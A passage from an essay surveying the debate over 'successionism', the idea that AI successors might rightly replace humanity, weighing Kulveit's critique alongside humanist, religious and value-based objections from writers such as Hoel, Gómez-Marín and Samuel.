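The history of the idea only partly fits Kulveit's theory. He expects the strain to be worst for people close to building human-level AI, but Moravec worked out his case in the 1970s, when his robot could barely cross a room. Kulveit can reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not who thought of it first. A survey could test this explanation by comparing people who build AI with people who know as much about it but have no stake in it. If the builders were no keener on machine successors, that would count against it.

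Kulveit puts his direct objections in an appendix. He accuses advocates of defending a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then acting as if they had defended a bold one, that whatever happens by default will be good. The accusation fits some of them well. The researcher who told Samuel he was okay with human extinction was making something like the bold claim. Faggella's definition is an example of the modest claim, but the accusation is unfair to him if he means what he says about slowing down.

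Kulveit also argues that people are nowhere near the limits of how wise they could become, so a wiser humanity should make any decision about succession. And since most people want their own children to inherit the future, he thinks succession would in practice require force or trickery. Both arguments are strong because they apply even if a worthy successor is possible. His last argument, that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled and suffered to get us here, is weaker. Minsky used the same debt to evolution to argue for building successors, and if it can be used to argue for either conclusion, it probably doesn't support either.

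Some advocates would accept less than the full replacement of humanity. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines a wonderful new kind of forest. He would be delighted for it to exist somewhere and to replace some poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. This position avoids much of Kulveit's criticism, but it also gives up the claim that humanity should make way, unless humanity counts as one of the poorer forests. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a good AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain anyway, just as dying parents would want a kind guardian for their house and garden but wouldn't die to get one.

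### Humanist and religious objections

Other critics object to what they see as contempt for human life. The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, in *The false religion of transhumanism*, calls the wish to go beyond humanity a death cult that would sacrifice our species for a supposedly happier one. Verdon himself describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" and talks about having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Calling a view a religion weakens any claim that physics alone leads to it, though it doesn't refute the view.

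The writer Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, pictures the long-term future as a fistfight between Nietzsche, Turing, the theologian Teilhard de Chardin and Shakespeare. All of their futures except Shakespeare's strike him as obviously horrible. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, writes of a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human".

Advocates reasonably reply that humans have always changed, and Samuel partly accepts this. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and nobody expects people a million years from now to look like us. A duty to remain human is hard to follow without knowing which changes would end our humanity, and Samuel thinks humanists have mostly avoided saying. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older version of humanism, which treats human nature as fixed, naive.

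Samuel herself argues that value is always value to someone. Faggella and the AI researcher at the hotel both spoke from a cosmic level, where a more valuable species can replace a less valuable one. She denies that anyone exists at that level to value anything, and says that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to the idea that people ought to step aside because the universe would prefer it. It doesn't show that people matter more than conscious machines would, because the machines would presumably be valuable to themselves. But people don't have to show that before they refuse to be replaced, and neither did Musk when Page called him a speciesist.
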